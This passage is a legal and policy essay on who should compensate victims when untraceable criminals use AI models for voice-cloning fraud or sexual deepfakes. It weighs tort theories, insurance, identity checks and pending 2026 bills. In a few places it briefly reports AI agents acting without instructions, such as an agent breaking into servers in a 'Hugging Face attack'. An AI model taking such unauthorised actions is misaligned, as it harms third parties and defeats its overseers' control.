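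Arup resembles the drydock's owner, because it could have prevented the loss more cheaply than the defendant, but on Friendly's reasoning that would not defeat its claim. Courts could also use his boundary to sort crimes. Impersonation is characteristic of voice-cloning services, but a fraudster can write a polite email about new bank details with any word processor. So the voice-cloning company might have to pay for a fraud, while the developer of a chatbot that wrote such an email would not. This resembles a test of marginal risk, but it applies to a whole kind of activity, so a voice-cloning company could not escape liability by pointing out that its competitors sell the same thing.

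Lane worked for the Coast Guard, which insisted on his having access to the ship, whereas a fraudster doesn't work for the AI developer and is probably breaking its rules. Keating also confines the argument to accidental physical injuries in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, but *Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 2023) refers more broadly to the "harms and wrongs" that modern industry predictably produces, which leaves more room for crime. Any one fraud is a stranger's deliberate choice, but a company with millions of users can expect some frauds every year. The main uncertainty in applying the theory to AI is whether that kind of predictability is enough to justify liability.

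Other supporters of enterprise liability are more cautious. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues for it when AI causes physical injury, as in a self-driving car crash, partly because the companies can insure against the remaining risk. Most AI fraud would fall outside his argument.

Keating cites a study of product liability decisions that found courts developed fairness arguments 18 per cent more often than efficiency arguments. The judges who relied on fairness also had more difficulty explaining why it led to their result.

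### Taking the rough with the smooth

Honoré separates responsibility from blame. If you unavoidably trip someone in the street, you aren't to blame, but you should apologise and help them up, which a passer-by has no duty to do. Under this idea, called outcome responsibility, people have to answer for the results of their actions, including unintended ones.

He defends it with the principle that someone who controls a situation and stands to gain from it should also accept the loss if it turns out badly. AI companies are happy to take credit when a customer uses a model to find a new drug. If that customer's choice doesn't cancel the company's credit, it's awkward to say that another customer's choice to commit fraud cancels all of the company's responsibility.

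But Honoré also limits responsibility. He counts the consequences of an act as part of what we have done only up to the point where someone else intervenes, and he notes that people often stop looking for causes when they reach a voluntary act. A fraudster's decision to steal is such an act. His theory therefore gives much weaker support for charging developers than the rough-and-smooth principle alone suggests. The principle also depends on control, which the developer of a hosted model has and the publisher of downloadable weights mostly gives up.

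Outcome responsibility may not require payment. For Honoré, acknowledging the harm and apologising can sometimes be enough. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, similarly asks how a person should behave given her connection to an outcome, rather than how others should treat her. For a developer, this might mean searching its records promptly, preserving what it finds and answering the police. By this standard, the woman who says xAI "went silent" during the search for the person who made images of her has a reasonable complaint, whether or not the company owes her damages.

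### What the developer did to the victim

*Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice* (Weinrib, 2001) offers careful developers their best defence. Corrective justice means undoing an injustice that one person has done to another. When a court orders a defendant to pay a plaintiff, Weinrib thinks the plaintiff should win for the same reason the defendant loses, which is that the defendant did the injustice the plaintiff suffered.

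This rules out many popular arguments for charging developers. A company's wealth and its ability to spread the loss among its customers are not reasons for it to pay this particular woman, because they have nothing to do with how the company treated her. Her need for money and the criminal's absence don't single out this company either.

Weinrib contrasts corrective justice with distributive justice, which concerns how to share a benefit or burden among any number of people. Sharing the cost of AI crime among everyone who profits from AI is a question of distributive justice, so in his view it can't justify a judgment against one defendant.

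The victim must also show that the defendant infringed one of her rights, since losing money is not enough by itself. Arup would have trouble meeting this requirement even against a careless developer, because its loss was purely financial. The theory does allow claims for carelessness. If a developer creates an unreasonable danger to a group of people, and one of them suffers the harm that made the danger unreasonable, the developer and the victim are linked in the way Weinrib requires.

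His argument is persuasive about lawsuits, but a legislature could still tax all developers to compensate victims, because legislators can openly decide how to share a burden. They would need a reason to tax developers rather than banks or ordinary taxpayers, and enterprise liability might supply one. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, thinks tort law itself should give more weight to sharing burdens and benefits fairly, so the two disagree partly about which institution should do the sharing. The choice may matter little to a victim, but it matters a great deal to developers, because a tax is a predictable cost that they share with their competitors, while a lawsuit can fall on one company because a criminal happened to choose its model.

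### Compensation without blame

A judgment against a developer can look like an accusation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, help to separate the question of blame from the question of payment. They describe four ways in which AI can leave responsibility missing:

- a culpability gap, when AI contributes to a harm that nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented, so that nobody deserves the blame;
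- a moral accountability gap, when people can't explain their own decisions, such as a doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis;
- a public accountability gap, when citizens can't get an explanation of an official decision, perhaps because a private company's system shaped it;
- an active responsibility gap, when the people who design or use AI are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or unable or unwilling to fulfil it.

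The Arup fraud has no culpability gap in this sense, because the fraudsters are clearly to blame. A stray AI agent is more likely to create such a gap if its developer could not have foreseen what it did.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list compensating victims among the purposes of blame, and they expect victims to receive less when nobody is culpable. But the law can provide compensation without blaming the company that pays. A British bank that refunds a defrauded customer, for example, isn't admitting carelessness. This makes a duty to compensate easier to justify than punishment. Punitive damages and public condemnation should depend on what the developer did wrong, however angry people are that the real criminal escaped. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention the related danger that people who can't find anyone to blame will look for a scapegoat.

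They also warn against "legal solutionism", which includes extending strict liability without changing how people behave. A developer could pay every claim through insurance while its engineers gave no thought to misuse. The victims would be compensated, but the active responsibility gap would be no smaller.

### Who would bear the burden

Suppose a voice-cloning service has a million subscribers, and criminals use it to steal $12,000 each from 1,000 people a year. If the company has to repay all the victims, it needs another $1 a month from each subscriber. Most subscribers would hardly notice, whereas $12,000 could be a large part of a victim's savings.

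The subscribers have done nothing wrong either, so it matters which of them pay. Keating objects both to leaving costs with the injured person and to spreading them across unrelated activities. On that principle, subscribers who use voice cloning should pay for voice fraud, but programmers who use the same company's coding assistant should not.

A loss of privacy can't be spread evenly across users the way a price increase can. If liability leads developers to identify every user, most people will lose little. But a woman who is secretly planning to leave a violent husband may stop asking for advice, and charging everyone else a dollar more wouldn't help her. Nor would it help people whose lawful requests a developer refuses for fear of liability. A rule that pushes companies towards identity checks therefore needs a stronger justification than one that only raises prices.

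Enterprise liability is fair to a company only if the company can pass on the cost or insure against it, which may be harder for small firms. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) says that mainstream legal theory relies on companies' insurance to compensate victims of AI, and argues that the theory is biased in favour of strict liability.

Smith (1989) listed products that people in Michigan could no longer buy because liability insurance was too expensive or unavailable, including a popular Jeep and safe substitutes for asbestos. The list is weak evidence about AI because it is old and was published by a free-market think tank. But a start-up with $500,000 in yearly revenue can't pass on a $2 million judgment to its customers. Exempting all small firms would be unfair to victims, though, because many nudify sites are small. It would be better to base an exemption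 on what the product does than on the size of the company.

A volunteer who gives a model away has no customers, so he can't raise prices to cover damages. Enterprise liability depends on sharing costs among people who profit, so it gives almost no reason to charge him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* lists who could bear the costs of misfortune: the victims, the community, those responsible, or someone else. Currently, victims bear the whole loss when the offender can't be reached. They are as innocent as a careful developer, so if it's unfair to charge an innocent party for a stranger's crime, the current arrangement is unfair too.

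The developer's best answer is that leaving the victim to bear a loss is different from using a court to take someone else's money to cover it. A court needs a reason to take that money from this particular company, and "somebody has to pay" isn't one. This answer is convincing in a lawsuit against a developer that took proper care, but much less convincing as an objection to a tax, since governments take money from blameless people all the time.

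### Four developers

Suppose someone makes a sexual deepfake of a woman and sends it to everyone in her office, and she becomes seriously ill. Nobody can identify the sender. Even if she could prove which model the sender used, any of four developers might have supplied it.

The careful developer runs the model itself, has sensible safeguards and keeps full account records, but the offender used a stolen identity to get past the safeguards. The anonymous seller has the same safeguards but accepts cryptocurrency, asks for no names and keeps no logs. The warned developer had received a report, with proof, about the same account two weeks earlier and did nothing. The volunteer tested his model reasonably well and then published the weights for free.

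The theorists were not writing about deepfakes, so the table applies their ideas rather than reporting their opinions.

| Developer | Non-reciprocal risk | Enterprise liability | Outcome responsibility | Corrective justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with records | Probably pays | Pays if such images are characteristic of its service | Should help find the offender, but may owe no damages | Doesn't pay |
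| Sells anonymous access | Probably pays | Pays if such images are characteristic of its service | Has a stronger duty, because it profits from the anonymity | Pays if the anonymity was an unreasonable danger to her |
| Ignored a warning | Pays | Pays | Probably pays | Pays |
| Volunteer | Might pay | Probably doesn't pay | Owes little beyond warning people | Doesn't pay if the release was careful |

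Charging a developer is easy to justify when it was warned about a particular account, could have closed it and chose to keep serving it, because the developer is not really being charged for a stranger's crime. Developers should get time to check reports, because some are false, but two weeks is plenty when a report comes with proof.

*Operational Agency* (2026), a law article, would extend this reasoning by treating a developer as knowing about any risk that its logs or internal risk assessments had identified. That is sensible if the logs point clearly to one dangerous account, but harsh if they contain a million weak alarms, nearly all false. The rule would also benefit the anonymous seller, who has no logs.

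The theories disagree most about the careful developer. Its records didn't help this victim, but it had done what it reasonably could to keep offenders traceable. If a court made the developer pay as much as the anonymous seller, the court would be ignoring the one difference between them that affects the victim's chance of finding the man responsible.

The volunteer might have to pay under Fletcher's theory because it doesn't take profit into account. That seems too harsh for someone who earned nothing and tested the model first, although his lack of profit doesn't help the woman. A public fund would suit this case better than a lawsuit.

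### Choosing not to know

A company that sells to anonymous customers will say that it didn't know who the customer was. Under Fletcher's theory, ignorance is an excuse only if the defendant couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and this company set up its sales so that it wouldn't know. British law treats a car hire firm that keeps no record of its drivers similarly.

Not knowing one's customers is a fault only when the danger to other people outweighs the good reasons for anonymity. Nobody thinks a bookshop is careless for accepting cash, and many libraries delete borrowing records to protect their readers. A translation service without accounts is also easy to defend. It is harder to defend a service that will clone anyone's voice for an anonymous payment, especially if it advertises that nobody can trace its customers.

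Developers also have options between full identification and no records. The developer of a general chatbot could let people use it without giving a name, keep connection records for a limited time, and release them only under a court order. It could ask for identification only from people who want the more dangerous functions.

The volunteer doesn't know his users either, but if he was at fault, it was for releasing a model he should have known was easy to abuse.

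Even when the company is at fault for not knowing who the offender is, it shouldn't necessarily pay for the whole crime. Suppose a court would award the victim $100,000 against the offender, and account records would have given her a 5 per cent chance of finding him and collecting it. By keeping no records, the company cost her a chance worth $5,000. The enforcement figures suggest that the real chance is often small, and it is smaller if the offender used a stolen identity.

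To claim the full $100,000 from the company, she would have to show that the anonymity led to the crime itself, meaning that the offender would not have dared to commit it from an account in his own name. That is plausible for a man harassing a colleague, but much less so for a professional gang with a supply of stolen accounts.

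## Forms that developer liability could take

Lawmakers who want to hold developers liable for crimes by unreachable offenders have five main designs to choose from. Some would make a company that sells anonymous access owe a victim far more than a careful developer would, while others would make it owe no more.

| Design | Trigger | Who pays | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence with a safe harbour | The developer was careless and fell short of an approved standard | The careless developer, otherwise the victim | Victims get nothing if the developer met the standard |
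| Strict liability with compulsory insurance and a cap | Someone used the model to cause harm | The developer's insurer, up to the cap | Insurers may not sell the cover |
| Liability for unidentified users | The developer can't say who the user was | The developer | The name may be false, or the person out of reach |
| Victims' fund | A crime involved AI | All developers, through a levy | It does little to prevent crime |
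| Regulation before release | A developer wants to release a model | The developer pays to comply, and the victim bears the loss | Nobody compensates the victim |

### Negligence with a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from a claim if the company has met certain conditions. Here, the developer would have to meet a written standard for preventing misuse. A developer that did not meet it would owe damages if a victim proved that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused her loss.

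Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, suggests that companies or a standards body could write the standard. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the standard and rely on its insurance, which a licensing system wouldn't allow. The main risk, according to the newsletter, is that courts would gradually weaken the protection.

The design gives careless developers a reason to reach the standard but gives nobody a reason to exceed it. Its main advantage is that it could give developers a reason to keep logs, which can ordinarily become evidence against them. If the standard required developers to keep account records for a year and act on credible warnings within days, those logs would help them defend themselves. For open-weight models, the standard could cover only what happens before release, such as testing whether the model can be retrained for fraud. A volunteer developer could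 meet it if someone provided the tests for free.

Hyperdimensional also imagines AI systems negotiating contracts that divide the risk between developers and their business customers. Participating developers would get protection from tort claims, and the contracts could provide compensation for bystanders. A reader objected that bystanders haven't agreed to any contract, and that the terms they would accept depend on what they could win without one. This objection applies strongly to victims of fraud and deepfakes, who usually have no dealings with the developer.

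The RISE Act, a Senate bill, contains a different kind of safe harbour. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about its training data, test results and known failures, and update it within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new flaw. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the protection, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. But the bill concerns professionals who use AI to serve clients, such as a doctor who relies on a model's treatment plan. A fraudster has no client, so the bill would not protect the developer from a lawsuit by the fraudster's victim or help the victim sue.

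### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

One design would require a developer to buy insurance before offering a model. The insurer would pay for harm from crimes people commit with the model, up to a cap, even if the developer had been careful.

Developers could share liability roughly as American nuclear operators do. The operator of a large plant must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each has an interest in the others' safety.

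Insurance can encourage developers to take care if the price depends on how careful they are. Suppose an insurer expects a developer's model to cause $40 million in claims a year, or $25 million with better safeguards. The insurer can offer a discount of up to $15 million, and the developer will install the safeguards if they cost less than the discount. But insurers need data to set such prices, and there is very little on how well safeguards prevent crime. The cap also removes any financial reason to prevent harm above it.

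The effect on record-keeping is uncertain. A developer would still prefer not to keep logs that help victims prove their claims, but its insurer might require logs to detect false claims.

American courts already apply strict liability to ultrahazardous activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous however carefully people do them. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues for treating advanced AI similarly, because nobody can remove all of its risk to digital infrastructure. He wrote soon after the Hugging Face attack, by which time Reuters had reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. His argument suits runaway agents better than voice cloning, because a blasting company sets off its own explosives, whereas the person who misuses a voice-cloning tool is usually not its developer.

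Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could hold back open-source AI and push developers into their customers' businesses. For example, a developer that must pay for harm done through a voice-cloning app built on its model may prefer to run the app itself to control how the model is used. That might improve safety, but it would leave fewer competitors.

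The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill on strict liability. Publishers of open weights would remain liable for five years after release, while hosts and companies that build on a model would be exempt. Victims could sue within six years of discovering the injury. The bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it would almost certainly not cover a fraud like the one against Arup.

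### What insurers are willing to cover

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professionals. It applies to claims arising from almost any use or development of AI.

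Insurers cover some AI losses. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay when an AI system performs worse than its maker promised, and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering similar failures in 2025. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition extended its cover for fraudulent transfers to include instructions given through deepfakes.

With these policies, the insurer can examine one system or one customer's payment controls. Insurers would find it much harder to price a developer's liability for every crime that strangers commit with its model, partly because a single flaw could let thousands of offenders succeed at once. All of these policies and exclusions predate the Hugging Face attack, which probably hasn't made insurers more willing to cover this liability.

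A legislature could require developers to insure each other through a pool, as nuclear operators do. The largest developers could probably afford this, but a small voice-cloning company might have to close or move abroad, which could have benefits as well as drawbacks.

### Liability for users the developer can't identify

A third design would make the developer pay compensation only if it couldn't tell police or a court, when asked, who had used its model. British law can similarly penalise a car's keeper for failing to identify the driver, though it doesn't make the keeper compensate anyone.

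Holding developers liable only when they cannot identify the perpetrator gives them a stronger reason to keep records than any other form of liability discussed here, but little reason to improve their safeguards. For example, a developer that let a customer clone a finance director's voice would owe nothing if it could name the customer.

The developer's liability depends on what counts as identifying a user. If the developer must supply the user's true name, it will have to pay whenever a criminal gets past its checks with stolen documents, even if those checks were good. If a reasonable check is enough, a careful developer owes nothing in that case, but the victim still doesn't learn who harmed her. The second rule is fairer to developers and still distinguishes careful ones from sellers that don't ask for names.

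Even a real name is of little use to the victim if the person is out of reach, as Park Jin Hyok is in North Korea.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the developer is liable for the victim's whole loss or only for the lost chance of collecting damages from the offender.

The rule works badly for open weights, because publishers can almost never identify their users. If it applied to publishers, they would owe damages for every crime anyone traced to their models, and most would stop publishing. If it exempted them, a developer could escape it by releasing its weights. The rule could instead apply to hosts that run open-weight models for paying customers, but it would then miss fraudsters who run the models on a good home computer.

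### What identity checks and logs would cost

Developers already check some of their users. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government ID before giving them API access to some advanced models, and in 2026 it added a verification scheme for security work. Cloud companies usually have a customer's payment details, which are far from proof of identity. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring these companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not finalised the rule by the end of 2025.

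Stripe, a payment company, has charged about $1.50 to check an ID document against a selfie. At that price, a service with a billion users would spend $1.5 billion to check them all, or $30 million to check only the 2 per cent who wanted voice cloning or advanced hacking tools.

Storing text is cheap. If a billion users each had ten exchanges a day of 10 kilobytes each, a year's worth would fill about 36.5 million gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost about $9 million a year. Images and video would take up much more space, but for text the serious objection to long retention is privacy.

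Identity documents are worth stealing. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. A duty to check every AI user's identity would create much larger collections of these documents.

Criminals can also get past the checks. In 2024 a site called OnlyFake sold realistic pictures of fake IDs for $15. Even a perfect check when an account opens doesn't help if someone later steals the customer's key, as Storm-2139 did to Microsoft's customers.

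From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of everyone who posted comments on them. The communications regulator found that abusive comments fell only from 13.9 to 13 per cent of the total in the first year. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck down the law. Professional fraudsters have more to lose from being traced than rude commenters do, but they are also better at hiding, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the Korean experience is a reason to limit identity checks to the functions that criminals most want, and to delete the documents once the check is complete.

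### A victims' fund

The United States has a fund that compensates people injured by certain vaccines. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A levy on AI developers could finance a similar fund for victims of AI-enabled harm.

The cost is hard to predict. Americans reported $893 million of AI-related losses to the FBI in 2025. If the companies that paid the levy had combined annual American revenue of $50 billion, covering those losses would take 1.8 per cent of it. But the possibility of compensation would encourage more victims to report. If only one in six does so now, and the others lost as much on average, claims could reach $5.4 billion, or nearly 11 per cent of revenue. Unreported losses are probably smaller on average, so this is closer to an upper limit, but it suggests that the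 fund would need a cap on each claim.

A flat levy does little to encourage care. If ten developers share the cost equally, one that prevents $1 million of claims saves itself only $100,000. The fund could charge more to developers whose models appear in more claims, but then it would have to find out which model each offender used, and developers would again have a reason not to keep records.

A levy on revenue would collect nothing from volunteers who release open-weight models for free, so customers of hosted models would pay for crimes that people commit with the free ones. Those customers might reasonably object, but the levy would still compensate victims.

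Iskandar Haykel's *AI Liability Report* (2025), published by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), examines lawsuits, safe harbours and no-fault compensation for harm by AI agents. According to ARI, Haykel wants policymakers to combine the three. A combination could also help with misuse by people who cannot be identified. For example, developers that met a standard for safeguards and records could pay a lower compensation levy, while victims could still sue careless developers.

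### Regulation before release

A government could instead test models before release, without changing the law on damages. This suits open weights best, because no one can control all the copies after release. A regulator can also require records without relying on the threat of lawsuits. How much care developers take would depend on what the regulator demands and whether it can tell if they have complied.

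*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American proposals of this kind. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
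- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government standards.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The White House is moving faster on external safety audits and has told the leading developers to hire auditors by 31 December.

Rules for the most dangerous models may do little about ordinary crime. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic has drafted a proposal that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A $10 million fraud is 1% of that damage threshold. A regulator could set separate rules for voice cloning, where the danger comes from many smaller crimes.

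The three bills differ in what they offer victims. The SAFE AI Act also contains a liability rule, so it isn't a pure example of this design. Its sponsors want civil penalties for violations too, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but such penalties normally go to the government.

### One $10 million loss under each design

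Suppose a fraudster clones an executive's voice and tricks a company into sending him $10 million. Police never identify him. In one version, he uses a hosted model after passing a reasonable identity check with stolen documents. In the other, he runs an open-weight model at home. Assume that the developer met the relevant standard in both cases and that the victim can somehow prove which model he used. The insurance cap is $50 million, and the fund pays up to $250,000 per claim.

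| Design | Victim receives: hosted model | Victim receives: open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence with a safe harbour | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability with insurance | $10 million | $10 million from an insured publisher, probably $0 from an uninsured volunteer |
| Liability for unidentified users | $0 if a reasonable check is enough, up to $10 million if the law demands a true name | $0 if publishers are exempt, up to $10 million if they aren't |
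| Victims' fund | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Regulation before release | $0 | $0 |

Strict liability looks by far the best for this victim, but only because in this example she can prove which model the fraudster used. If she had a 10 per cent chance of proving it, her claim would be worth $1 million on average before legal costs, which is still more than the fund would pay.

Victims with smaller losses, however, would get more from the fund. A pensioner who lost $50,000 would have a claim worth $5,000 on average under strict liability, which is too little to interest most lawyers, while the fund would pay her the full $50,000. On these figures, strict liability is worth more only to victims who lost over $2.5 million, most of whom would be companies.

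If the hosted developer had carelessly failed to meet the standard, the first design could also provide up to $10 million, though the developer could still argue that the fraudster would have switched to another model.

### Which proposals would cover a stranger's misuse

Most American proposals from autumn 2026 respond to the Hugging Face attack, so they focus on what agents do without instructions. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This describes an agent that breaks into a server by itself, but doesn't naturally extend to a model that clones a voice at a customer's request.

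*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. This draft, too, seems mainly about the agent's own conduct.

The senators' proposal of 30 September is harder to classify. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes the senators' aim more broadly as liability for misuse. If an unknown person told an agent to attack a hospital, that person would be the operator, and the hospital would need the bill to make the developer liable for that person's decision. It is unclear whether the bill would do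 so. The bill would not cover a deepfake fraud that involved no hacking.

The AI LEAD Act fits misuse better because it builds on product liability. According to the text on congress.wiki, a claimant could win by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Fraud is a foreseeable risk of voice cloning, so a victim could argue that the developer should have required proof of the speaker's consent, though she would still have to identify the model.

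According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill also treats a company or person who deploys an AI system as its developer if they substantially modify it or intentionally misuse it. This makes sense when a known company has removed the safeguards. But when someone who can't be identified has removed them, the rule adds a defendant nobody can find, whom the original publisher will probably blame. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability (2026) handles this better. Under that bill, the developer remains responsible unless someone alters the model both substantially and unforeseeably, and it's easy to foresee that people will strip the safeguards from open weights.

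Other proposals conflict. A draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). But The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. A victim's claim against the developer would then fail even if the developer had been careless. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that by October the White House favoured lawsuits over new rules, though experts doubted that existing law covered rogue agents.

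| Proposal | Latest status found | Misuse by an unknown person | A model's unintended actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | Safety rules, but apparently no liability | Developer liable to third parties |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill, December 2026 | Approval before release may reduce it | Approval before release may reduce them |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill, December 2026 | Outside checks may reduce it | Outside checks may reduce them |
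| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Apparently not | Easier for third parties to sue |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced by 1 October 2026 | Unclear, and only for hacking | Liability for hacking |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 | Possibly, if a safer design was available | Possibly, on the same test |
| RISE Act | Introduced in June 2025, with no co-sponsors or later action listed in April 2026 | Not covered | Conditional immunity for errors in professional use |

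None of these bills is law, and any that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, which may help it in the next Congress. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally backed Trahan's revised version.

Some European politicians want new rules to fill the gap left by the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the case for such rules with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Much of that debate also concerns agents that cause harm during testing, before anyone can misuse them.
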